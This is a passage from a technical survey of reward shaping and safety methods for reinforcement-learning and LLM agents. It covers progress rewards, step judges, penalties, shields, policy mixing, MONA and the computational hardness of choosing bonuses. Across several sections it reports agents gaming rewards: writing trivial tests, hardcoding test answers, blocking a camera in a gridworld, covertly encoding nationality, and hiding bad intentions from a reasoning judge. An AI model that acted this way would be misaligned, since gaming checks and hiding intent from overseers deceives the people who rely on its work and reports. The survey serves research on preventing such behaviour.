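Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reward an agent for progress within a run. The agent attempts tasks on five kinds of website by clicking and typing. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals, such as opening the right page and finding the right item, and later checks which ones the agent has achieved.

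These checks become progress labels for successful runs. In a nine-step run with three subgoals, suppose the agent achieves the first two on steps 2 and 4. Progress rises evenly to 1/3 on step 2 and 2/3 on step 4, and then to 1 at the end of the run. Step 7 therefore gets a label of 0.87. A second model learns to predict this progress, P, from the task and the run so far, and the agent receives

task reward + α × (P after the action − P before it)

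Completing the subgoals is a useful but imperfect sign of success. Test runs that completed all of them usually succeeded, but about 40% of successful runs skipped at least one. The share of subgoals completed was better for ranking runs. It was higher for a random successful run than for a random failed one about 84% of the time.

The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, but the invariance theorem doesn't cover it because the potential of the final state stays in the total instead of being set to zero. Wang and colleagues also train the agent's value estimate only on success, so that estimate doesn't cancel the bonus in the advantage as it would in ordinary shaping. An action that raises predicted progress therefore gets extra credit even if it doesn't make success more likely.

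Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, initially completed 6.4% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. Imitating demonstrations raised its success rate to 30.9%, and the full method raised it to 43.0%. WebRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, reached 35.1% from the same starting point. Removing only the progress model from the full method lowered the success rate to about 35%, so the shaping reward added about eight percentage points, or 13 tasks. This gain depended on the rest of the training method. With a different rule for updating the policy, the agent reached only about 33% even with the shaping reward.

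The agent got stuck in about 21% of runs, down from 33% after imitation. But it also stopped at the wrong point more often, in about 31% of runs. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in all their trained agents and attribute it to the reward for finishing, so the progress bonus is probably not the main cause. The model that judged success during training could also miss errors in an answer if the agent had reached the right page.

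Subgoals can help without any reward. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received a checklist and tracked its own progress, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1% with no further training. Agents in the grid worlds with behaviour trees also benefited from observing their progress.

### Credit up to the first mistake

Practising on live apps and websites is slow, so Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR-RL*, trained an agent to use a smartphone from about 15,000 recorded expert runs. The model proposes eight actions at every recorded screen. The program links the first proposal from each screen into one simulated run, the second proposals into another, and so on. It compares each action with the expert's and cuts each run off at its first invalid action.

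Valid actions before that point get positive rewards and invalid ones get penalties. The program then adjusts the positive rewards so that the run's total equals

average action score + run length / expert's run length + 1 if the task is complete

A perfect run earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and one that goes wrong after 60% of the task earns about 1.6. Two failed runs can therefore earn different rewards, and the early actions of a failed run can still receive credit.

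Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with GRPO using sparse rewards for whole runs. Both agents started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and first practised individual actions. On recorded tasks of 14 steps or more, where the agents received only the overall instruction, the agent trained with the new reward had a success rate per step of about 0.66, compared with 0.58 to 0.60 for the GRPO agent. On tasks of 6 to 13 steps, the rates were about 0.70 and 0.66 to 0.67. The GRPO agent also got worse late in training, while the other agent kept improving.

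These tests use expert labels much like the ones that supplied the reward. A high success rate per step also doesn't guarantee a completed task. If each of 14 steps succeeded independently with probability 0.66, the whole task would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The agent completed 33.7% of tasks in AndroidWorld, where it used working apps, and an agent trained on almost ten times as many runs completed 33.3%. Zhou and colleagues did not include their GRPO agent in that comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

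Because the method relies on recordings of experts, an agent can also lose credit for taking a different but equally good route, and it never has to recover from a screen that no expert reached.

### Why Tev changes the objective on purpose

Tev can measure progress exactly, because its makers build each task backwards from a correct result. A program creates that result, such as a clean sales database, and then damages the files that the agent receives. The agent has to repair them with terminal commands. Since the program has the correct state for each stage, it can score the agent's files after every turn.

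The score Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum over checkpoints. Each checkpoint gets no more credit than its weakest prerequisite, so a correct summary built on a wrong table earns nothing. The total reward is

1 if the agent submits a correct result + 0.25 × final Φ

The agent receives the second part as 0.25 times the change in Φ on each turn. For each turn, training compares the return, which is the total reward from that turn onward, with the returns of other attempts at the same turn. Suppose an agent reaches Φ = 0.69 and then overwrites a good table, which lowers Φ to 0.26, where it stays. The turn that overwrote the table has a return of 0.25 × (0.26 − 0.69) ≈ −0.11, even though the whole attempt earns 0.065.

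If the final potential were zero, as in standard shaping, every failed attempt would again have the same total reward, and comparing rewards within a group would not show which attempt did better. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential and give up policy invariance. In 24 groups of eight attempts at damaged databases, every attempt failed the final check, but progress scores differed within every group.

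Any successful attempt still earns 1.25, while no failed one can earn more than 0.25. This preserves the order between success and failure for single attempts, but not between agents that succeed only some of the time. Suppose one agent succeeds in 10% of attempts and its failures end at Φ = 0.9 on average, while another succeeds in 20% and its failures end at 0. Their expected rewards are

0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33 and 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25

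The less successful of two agents can receive the higher reward, but Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This guarantee is weak on tasks that a model solves 3% of the time, because most early improvements are smaller than 20 points.

To test the reward, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 264 of the easier tasks with several versions of it. The evaluation used 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam:

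| Training reward | Average score | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in five | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Φ itself on every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |
| Changes in Φ, compared across all turns | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Changes in Φ, compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

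The rise from 6% to 11% is one extra task out of 18. The saving in computation is clearer. Training on the final result alone took almost twice as long per step, probably because the program had to discard so many groups and sample new ones.

Training on the full set of tasks raised the single-attempt success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, from 12% to 16%, and the number of tasks it solved when given five tries from three to five. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved five tasks, but averaged 28% in single attempts. On 18 harder terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the trained model's success rate rose from 4% to 10%. These larger gains combine the effects of the new tasks and the new reward.

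### Step judges and how agents exploit them

In most tasks, the correct state after each stage isn't known, so designers often train a model, usually called a process reward model, to judge the steps. People can label the steps it learns from, or a program can continue the run several times from each step and record how often it succeeds. According to Yang and colleagues, the automatic labels are cheaper but often worse.

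Scoring a step by where it leads is more useful than scoring it by how sensible it looks. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions by following links between facts. When the model chose each link by its immediate score, it often started with a promising link that led to a dead end, and it rarely recovered. Looking a few links ahead greatly reduced the problem. The experiment tested choices at run time, but a training reward based on the same scores would favour the same bad links.

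If the judge estimates the chance of eventual success, its score can serve as a potential. Using the score itself as the reward on every turn encourages delay. An agent that reaches a score of 0.6 and then reads the same file ten more times receives an extra 6 in reward. If the reward is only the change in the score, those ten turns add nothing.

The Tev experiment included this mistake. When the agent received Φ itself as reward on every turn, its attempts became longer and more of them ran out of space before it submitted anything. The problem was how the progress score was given as reward, not the accuracy of the score.

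Rewarding changes in the judge's score doesn't correct for a judge that overrates the final state. If a confident but false report raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent still receives the extra 0.3. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel that gain, but would also remove the partial credit that makes groups of failed attempts informative. A designer who wants to keep that credit has to rely on the judge's final score.

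Yang and colleagues report that adding up step scores is a main cause of exploitation, and that counting only the lowest score still to come substantially reduces it. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a sum of 2. Adding five empty but harmless steps, each scored 0.9, would raise the sum to 6.5 but leave the minimum at 0.2.

Judging an agent's written reasoning can also teach the agent to hide bad intentions. Yang and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which light pressure on the reasoning improved performance, but heavy penalties for bad intentions had this effect. The reasoning then looked better to the judge, although the models' behaviour could remain the same.

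Tev's makers tried to close such gaps before training. They accepted a task only if 14 ways of cheating, including empty files and copied inputs, all scored zero. They also kept the scoring code out of the files the agent could see. These safeguards are possible because the right answer is known in advance, which is rarely true of open-ended work.

### The case for rewarding only the outcome

A reward for the final result is simpler to write and leaves the agent free to find a method the designer didn't expect. It also gives the agent less to exploit, because each extra reward term is another quantity the agent can raise without doing the task. Yang and colleagues make both points but add that an agent can reach the right result for the wrong reasons.

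Whether a reward for the outcome alone is enough depends largely on how often the agent already succeeds. In the TravelPlanner experiment, the models succeeded in 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7% of tests after imitation. At those rates, at least 56%, 35% and 17% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success at the start, but many others would contain at least one. The sparse reward worked almost as well as the others. On Tev's tasks, where successes were rarer, the smaller model gained nothing from it.

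A designer can also keep the simple reward and start with demonstrations or easier tasks. This helps only if the agent starts succeeding often enough before the computing budget runs out.

The final check also has to be right. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write the final checks from only the files the agent could see, instead of using the hidden correct result. With these checks, 88% of the groups sampled in training were useless, and the trained model's average score was 0.24, compared with 0.25 without training.

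### Limiting tools, formats and length

A designer can limit what a language-model agent does by choosing its tools, but the number of tools is a poor measure of how much choice the agent has left. The travel agent's six tools only look up information, while the Tev agent can write and run almost any program through its one tool, a terminal.

A model can still write a command for a tool after the tool's description is removed from its instructions. The surrounding program can reject the command, which uses up a turn, or prevent the model from writing it through constrained decoding, which masks every token that would break a required format. Yang and colleagues describe a version that also tracks which tool the model is calling and allows only valid names and parameters. As with other action masks, training should compute its gradient from the masked probabilities.

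A mask on single tokens guarantees a valid command but can distort the choice between commands. Suppose a model starts a command one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time. Without a mask, only 1% of commands with the first beginning would be valid, compared with all of those with the second. The second beginning would then account for 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 92% of the valid commands. With a token mask that allows both beginnings, the model still picks the first 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it into an ending it would rarely have chosen.

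The alternative is to leave all tokens available and penalize errors. Wu and colleagues gave zero reward to any attempt with a format error. This is simple, but the agent gets no credit for an otherwise good plan if it misplaces one symbol.

Limits on turns and tokens prevent endless runs, but they also change which attempts succeed. Tev allowed 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per attempt. Before training, the 27B model used a median of 19 calls, yet 52% of its attempts ran out of tokens before it submitted a result. In one group of eight attempts after training, five ran out of tokens before submitting, and one had built a complete database but never submitted it. That attempt scored zero on the final check but received the full progress reward of 0.25.

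Training methods differ in how they treat attempts that run over the limit. Wu and colleagues counted them in the group's average but did not update the model on them, so the agent learned nothing directly from running over. Among the methods that Yang and colleagues survey, ThinkPrune gives these attempts zero reward and gradually tightens the limit, while DAPO applies a penalty that grows with the excess, so an attempt does not lose all credit for going one token over.

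A discount factor below 1 would also favour shorter runs without a separate penalty, but it may lead the agent to skip useful checks on tasks that need many turns.

The travel, website, smartphone and Tev experiments each kept the same tools throughout training, so they don't show whether a smaller set would help these agents learn faster. Wu and colleagues made tools fail at random while training the 3B model with the semi-dense reward. Failures in up to 5% of calls did little harm, but at 10% the model learned more slowly and did clearly worse, even when all tools worked in the final test. These failures were unpredictable, whereas a deliberate restriction would let the agent learn from the start which tools it can rely on.

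## Keeping an agent away from unwanted behaviour

If the task reward makes a harmful route the best one, shaping that preserves the best policy preserves the harm as well. Four methods can steer the agent elsewhere, and they require different things from the designer:

| Method | What the designer must supply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A way to detect violations during training | The agent accepts the penalty or gives up the task |
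| Shield | An exact safety rule and a model of the environment | The real environment differs from the model |
| Adjusting a trained policy | A program that scores actions for harm | The program makes mistakes, and the agent gets worse at its task |
| Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) | An overseer who can judge actions in advance | A harmful action looks good to the overseer |

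### Penalties

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The direct route takes 4 moves and crosses a flower bed on the second. A detour takes 10 moves. With γ = 0.95, the direct route is worth 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 and the detour 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.630. A penalty p for entering the flower bed lowers the value of the direct route by 0.95p, so the robot takes the detour only if p is above 0.239.

A very large penalty seems the safe choice, but it works only if the detour carries no risk. Suppose the robot slips into the flower bed on the second move of the detour 10% of the time and then continues without delay. The detour is now worth 0.630 − 0.095p, which is negative once p exceeds 6.6. Standing still is worth 0, so with a larger penalty the robot never sets out. The range of penalties that work depends on the discount factor and the length of the detour:

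| γ | Moves in the detour | Penalties that make the robot take it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.27 to 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 50 | None |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.06 to 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.40 to 6.2 |

In the second row, discounting reduces the value of the detour to 0.081 before any penalty. The robot takes the direct route if the penalty is below about 0.90 and stands still if it is higher. No size of penalty produces the right behaviour, so the designer has to raise γ.

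Late penalties also have to be larger. Consider a task that continues past the goal, with a risk-free detour and a penalty p for crossing the flower bed that arrives 50 steps late. At γ = 0.95, p must exceed 3.1 instead of 0.239. At γ = 0.99, the threshold rises only from 0.057 to 0.095.

### Shields

A shield blocks or replaces an action before it can break a safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) compute the shield from a rule written in formal logic and a model of what each action might lead to. The calculation assumes the worst possible result of each action. It starts with all states that obey the rule and repeatedly removes those in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, until no more can be removed. In each remaining state, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

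A water tank shows why the calculation has to cover more than the next step. The tank holds 100 litres, an open valve adds at most 2 litres per step, and once opened the valve stays open for three steps. At 95 litres, opening it cannot cause an overflow on the next step but could bring the level to 101 litres after three. Working backwards from the 100-litre limit gives a maximum safe level of 98 litres with one open step left, 96 with two and 94 with three. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 94 litres.

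This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the valve can actually add 3 litres per step, the shield still allows the agent to open it at 94 litres, and the level can reach 103. If the designer assumes 10 litres per step to be safe, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 70 litres, and the agent can no longer take many harmless actions.

In many environments every action carries some risk, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would block them all. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) instead block actions that are much more likely to lead to a violation than the safest action available. Small risks still add up over long tasks, as the errors of a learned mask do. An independent 0.1% risk of a violation at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000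 steps.

Forbidding an action can also leave an agent other ways to do the same harm. An agent that cannot delete a file, for example, may still be able to overwrite it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example of stopping a computer-using agent from fully deleting files, and note that such limits suit well-understood environments with few ways to reach any given outcome.

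### Adjusting action probabilities after training

A designer can also leave the trained agent as it is and change its choices while it runs. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, mix two sets of action probabilities:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × probability based on a harm classifier

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with labels for harmful choices such as deception, theft and killing. For each of ten games, they trained a Q-learning agent to score points. Classifiers trained on other games, with an average accuracy of 89%, then estimated which available actions involved a given harm.

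Unlike a shield, mixing the agent's policy with a classifier-based policy makes a harmful action rarer without ruling it out. In one scene, the player can kill a wounded man or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the agent's policy would kill him with probability 0.9 and the classifier-based policy with probability 0.05. Mixing the two policies with α = 0.5 still gives a probability of 0.475. Over ten independent choices like this, the agent would kill at least once 99.8% of the time, and even with α = 1 it would do so 40% of the time.

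Mujtaba and colleagues compared their method with an agent that had learned under a penalty for actions that a classifier considered harmful. Harm is measured relative to a random player, whose level is 100:

| Agent | Game points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
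| Adjusted afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Adjusted afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |

Each adjusted agent was meant to avoid one kind of harm. The last two columns show the agents meant to avoid killing and deception, respectively, and the other columns average over all the adjusted agents.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that adjusting agents after training gives more ethical behaviour than penalising them during training. That holds for specific harms, especially with α = 1, but the agents with α = 1 scored no more points than a random player. For violations overall, the training penalty seems the better trade-off. Agents trained with it kept 93% of the original points, while those adjusted with α = 0.5 kept 53% and had a level of violations only about 6 points lower.

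Part of the loss comes from interrupting plans that need many correct actions in a row. An agent that knows the combination of the ten-position lock opens it in ten steps. If a designer gives each of its actions a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one, each action is correct with probability 0.625, and opening the lock takes 291 steps on average.

The main advantage of adjustment is that the designer can change the target without retraining. But reducing one harm can increase another. Agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a less serious wrong as the alternative to killing. Mujtaba and colleagues also used adjustment to steer the penalty-trained agents towards harm, and killing and deception rose almost to the level of the agents trained only for points.

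### The same comparison in cyber defence

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulated computer network, where a defender removes malware and restores machines while an attacker breaks in. The task reward left out three critical kinds of server, including those that store data and handle log-ins, so a defender trained with PPO did nothing to protect them.

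One remedy was a bonus during training for actions that protected these servers. Another mixed the trained policy with a protective one, using a fixed α. An adaptive version set α to 1 whenever a critical server was compromised and to 0 otherwise. The table shows the results when the aim was to protect confidential data from an attacker that roamed the network looking for critical servers. The damage score covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, with the most weight on confidentiality:

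| Defender | Protective actions, 16 machines | Damage | Task reward | Protective actions, 61 machines | Damage | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0% | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0% | 0.63 | −9,248 |
| PPO | 0% | 0.61 | −588 | 0% | 0.61 | −2,358 |
| Training bonus | 90% | 0.27 | −723 | 6% | 0.35 | −4,028 |
| α = 0.5 | 53% | 0.29 | −991 | 50% | 0.31 | −4,560 |
| α = 1 | 100% | 0.27 | −3,648 | 100% | 0.31 | −16,992 |
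| Adaptive α | 52% | 0.28 | −970 | 52% | 0.32 | −4,332 |

On the small network, the training bonus was the best choice because it limited the damage as well as any other method and reduced task reward the least. On the large network, protective actions made up a much smaller share of the agent's actions. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare to learn from as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673.

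The collapse looks less complete in the damage scores, because the bonus still cut damage from 0.61 to 0.35. When the aim was availability, which depends on all the critical servers, damage stayed at 0.61. With α = 0.5, it fell to 0.14, but the task reward dropped to −17,833, far below that of a defender that only monitored the network.

The share of protective actions also makes the adjusted defenders look better than they are, because α sets it almost directly. On the small network, raising α from 0.5 to 1 almost doubled the share but reduced damage only from 0.29 to 0.27, and the defender earned less task reward than one that took no defensive action.

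Adaptive adjustment barely reduced performance when an attacker ignored the critical servers. On the small network, it earned −731 against such an attacker, compared with −729 for plain PPO. Its weakness is that it reacts only after an attack on a critical server has succeeded.

### MONA: rewarding each step on its own

Penalties, shields and harm classifiers all need someone to specify or recognise the unwanted behaviour. MONA, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in January 2025, is meant for harmful plans that nobody would recognise. It changes what the agent learns from at each step:

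ordinary training: immediate reward + discounted later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent optimises only its immediate reward, as with γ = 0, so all the foresight comes from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. An overseer who checks only whether the tests are correct gives 0.9 to both thorough and trivial tests. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, for a reward of 0.6 or 1. Ordinary training without discounting adds this to the first step's reward, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial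 ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.9 either way because it doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps, so the overseer doesn't have to notice the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. Because a MONA agent has an incentive to influence approval, it can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

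Like MONA, Cheng and colleagues' heuristic method with λ = 0 optimises a single step plus a guess about the future. But their guess depends on the state the agent actually reaches, whereas MONA's approval must not depend on real outcomes.

In one experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. With MONA, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality. But when the approval came from scoring the decision made by a frozen copy of the model, the MONA agent learned to encode nationality too.

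### Tests, boxes and a blocked camera

In the test-writing experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another language model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and was scored mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. Both training methods used the same rewards, with ten runs each. The ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests and earned more reward than the MONA agents. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training, but their programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

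MONA did not remove hacks that fit into one step. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. They discouraged this with a penalty for long programs.

The gridworld, called Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view and then push in two boxes. If the honest solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, their returns are 0.94 and 1.80. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time solved the task honestly, while agents that optimised over many steps blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent had to look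 further ahead to solve the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking.

In a version trained with PPO, ordinary agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA agents never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed these figures from the original team's published data rather than a new full-length PPO run, so the confirmation is not an independent replication.

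Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

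### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent learns a surprising strategy only if the overseer can see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of the move, so training with MONA would probably not have found it. They consider this limitation acceptable for systems far more capable than people, but in January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring instead.

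Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise over several steps, at the risk of bringing back the hacks. They also have to choose the size of a step. An agent that writes and runs a whole program in one step has much more room to cause harm than one that needs approval for each command.

Even small steps don't guarantee that an agent will avoid unwanted behaviour. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note that every step of a harmful plan might look best to the overseer. An agent might also acquire long-term goals that its training didn't reward and take an action that commits it to them.

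### What approximate rewards can lead to

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises an approximate reward for outcomes. The paper compares the agent's results with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any information, which is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over and stays down. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward and may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold v, set between the values of the two baselines.

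They prove that, to stay above the threshold, the approximate reward must contain at least this much information about the true one:

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))] bits

Here u is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward. Each outcome has an average chance of being achievable by a capable agent across the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these averages. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to identify about 1/p acceptable ones in the reward before the agent can expect to reach any of them.

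The bound depends almost entirely on the assumptions. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the bracket equals 2.33 bits. If p is 10⁻⁶, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is easy to supply. If p is 10⁻¹⁵, the bound is about 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that real tasks are harder still. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe outcome could take terabytes and that a reward might need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

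The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of any other. But someone who objects to one power cut will object to most others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, and p then refers to the group that is easiest to reach. Marklund and colleagues expect this p to be tiny as well. But if one broad group were almost always within reach, the bound would shrink to a few bits. The danger therefore depends on how well a reward learned from some outcomes generalises to others.

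A third theorem concerns agents that stay close to a harmless starting policy. For any amount of information above zero, some approximate reward and some strength of optimisation do better than the uninformed policy, provided the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value. This supports common practices such as stopping training early or keeping a language model close to its original version. But the theorem doesn't specify how strong the optimisation should be, and a designer who uses the approximate reward to decide will tend to optimise too strongly. The results cover only rewards for outcomes, so they don't apply directly to MONA's approval, which is a reward for actions.

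### Changing the environment instead

If an agent does its task well but causes minor damage, it can be easier to change its surroundings than to change the agent. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, describe a robot that pushes a box across a rug and dirties it, because its model of the task doesn't include the rug. The robot shows its user some planned routes, and the user picks the change with the largest value of

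reduction in damage − cost of the change

The robot then plans again, and the user undoes the change if the robot can no longer do its task well enough or if the damage hasn't fallen. In the simulation, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square of rug and removing the rug costs 0.4 per square. If the rug covers nine squares and dirtying it counts as damage of 5, the sheet has a net value of 3.2 and removal 1.4, so the user should choose the sheet.

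The robot's policy stays the same if the change affects only things the policy doesn't depend on. The same behaviour then does less harm.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared this with having the user reject harmful actions, which the robot then removed from its choices. Removing only the rejected actions did not reduce the damage, because the robot often chose an equally harmful alternative. Predicting which other actions the user would reject helped somewhat. Five or fewer sample routes were enough to find a change to the environment that avoided the damage and left the policy intact.

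One change to the environment can also help many agents. In a driving simulation with 10 to 300 cars, filling a pothole protected every car that used the road, while feedback had to be given to each car separately. The method suits damage that users can notice and can tolerate at first. In a survey with 180 valid responses about a household robot, 74% of participants were willing to put down a protective sheet.

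## The difficulty of computing the best bonuses

The agent needs a bonus of slightly more than 0.043 per step to stay in cell 0 of the five-cell corridor, and this is easy to calculate. A larger task may have thousands of actions that could be given a bonus and a budget large enough for only a few of them, so the designer has to choose which behaviour to encourage.

In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues define the problem for a task of H steps without discounting. The agent has a reward R_A, and the designer has a different reward R_D for the same task. The designer first announces a bonus b(s, a) of zero or more for each action in each state. The agent then follows its best policy for R_A + b. The designer's problem is to

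choose b to maximise the expected total of R_D, with the sum of all b(s, a) at most B

The budget B counts every bonus offered, including those the agent never collects. The designer knows both rewards and all transition probabilities, so the only difficulty is computing the best bonuses.

If R_A and R_D are the same, the agent's best policy is also best for the designer, so no bonus is needed. The difficulty therefore applies to steering an agent whose aims differ from the designer's, not to shaping that only speeds up learning.

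### Classes of difficulty

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. The input here is the list of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed solution is quick to check. It includes the question "Can bonuses within the budget give the designer at least 5?", because anyone who has the bonuses can quickly compute the agent's response.

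A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, and they think it even less likely that a PSPACE-hard problem has one.

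### Packing a knapsack

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the designer's problem is NP-hard by turning the knapsack problem into a task. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In the task, the agent enters one of n branches at random, each with equal probability. In each branch it can do nothing, or take an action that reduces its own reward but benefits the designer. A bonus equal to that reduction is just enough to make the agent take the action, provided it breaks ties in the designer's favour.

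Suppose there are three branches and a budget of 0.7:

| Branch | Cost to the agent | Value to the designer | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.40 |

A designer who picks branches by value per unit of cost starts with branch 3, which has a value of 0.7. The remaining budget of 0.2 is too small to add another branch. The best choice is branches 1 and 2, which together cost exactly 0.7 and have a total value of 0.9. Since the agent reaches each branch a third of the time, the designer's expected reward is 0.233 with branch 3 and 0.3 with branches 1 and 2.

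With n branches, there are 2ⁿ sets of branches that the bonuses could favour. An algorithm that always found the best bonuses quickly would also solve every knapsack problem quickly, and the knapsack problem is NP-hard.

The difficulty of this task comes from chance rather than a long horizon, since the task lasts only two steps. The designer has to divide the budget among branches before knowing which one the agent will reach. In a tree without chance, every policy leads to a single leaf, and the designer can check the leaves one by one.

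The hardness result goes back to *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), which also used the knapsack problem. The agent meets the items one at a time and takes or leaves each, with no chance involved. Different routes often pass through the same states, so there are far more routes than states. With 20 items, the task has 42 states and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 routes. The paper's budget limits the discounted bonus that the agent expects to collect rather than the sum of all the bonuses on offer, but the problem is NP-hard with either limit.

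### Sudden jumps

Many optimisation methods work poorly for bonuses because they change their settings slightly and keep whatever improves the result. In branch 1, the agent does the favour for a bonus of 0.3 but not for 0.299. Small increases below that threshold have no effect, so the designer can't tell when a bonus is close to it. The budget has thresholds too. Cutting it from 0.7 to 0.69 lowers the best total value from 0.9 to 0.7, because the budget no longer covers the bonuses for branches 1 and 2 together.

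The best choice often lies right at a jump in the payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a leader plays its first action with probability p and a follower responds. The leader earns 3 + p if p is at most 1/2, but only 1 + p above that, because the follower switches to another action. The best p is therefore 1/2, which earns 3.5, while a slightly larger p earns about 1.5.

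At that point the agent is indifferent, so the result depends on how it breaks ties. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does what the designer prefers. They also show that a small extra bonus can remove the need for this assumption in tasks that never return to an earlier state. A learning agent's value estimates contain errors, so in practice a designer would want an extra bonus large enough to outweigh them.

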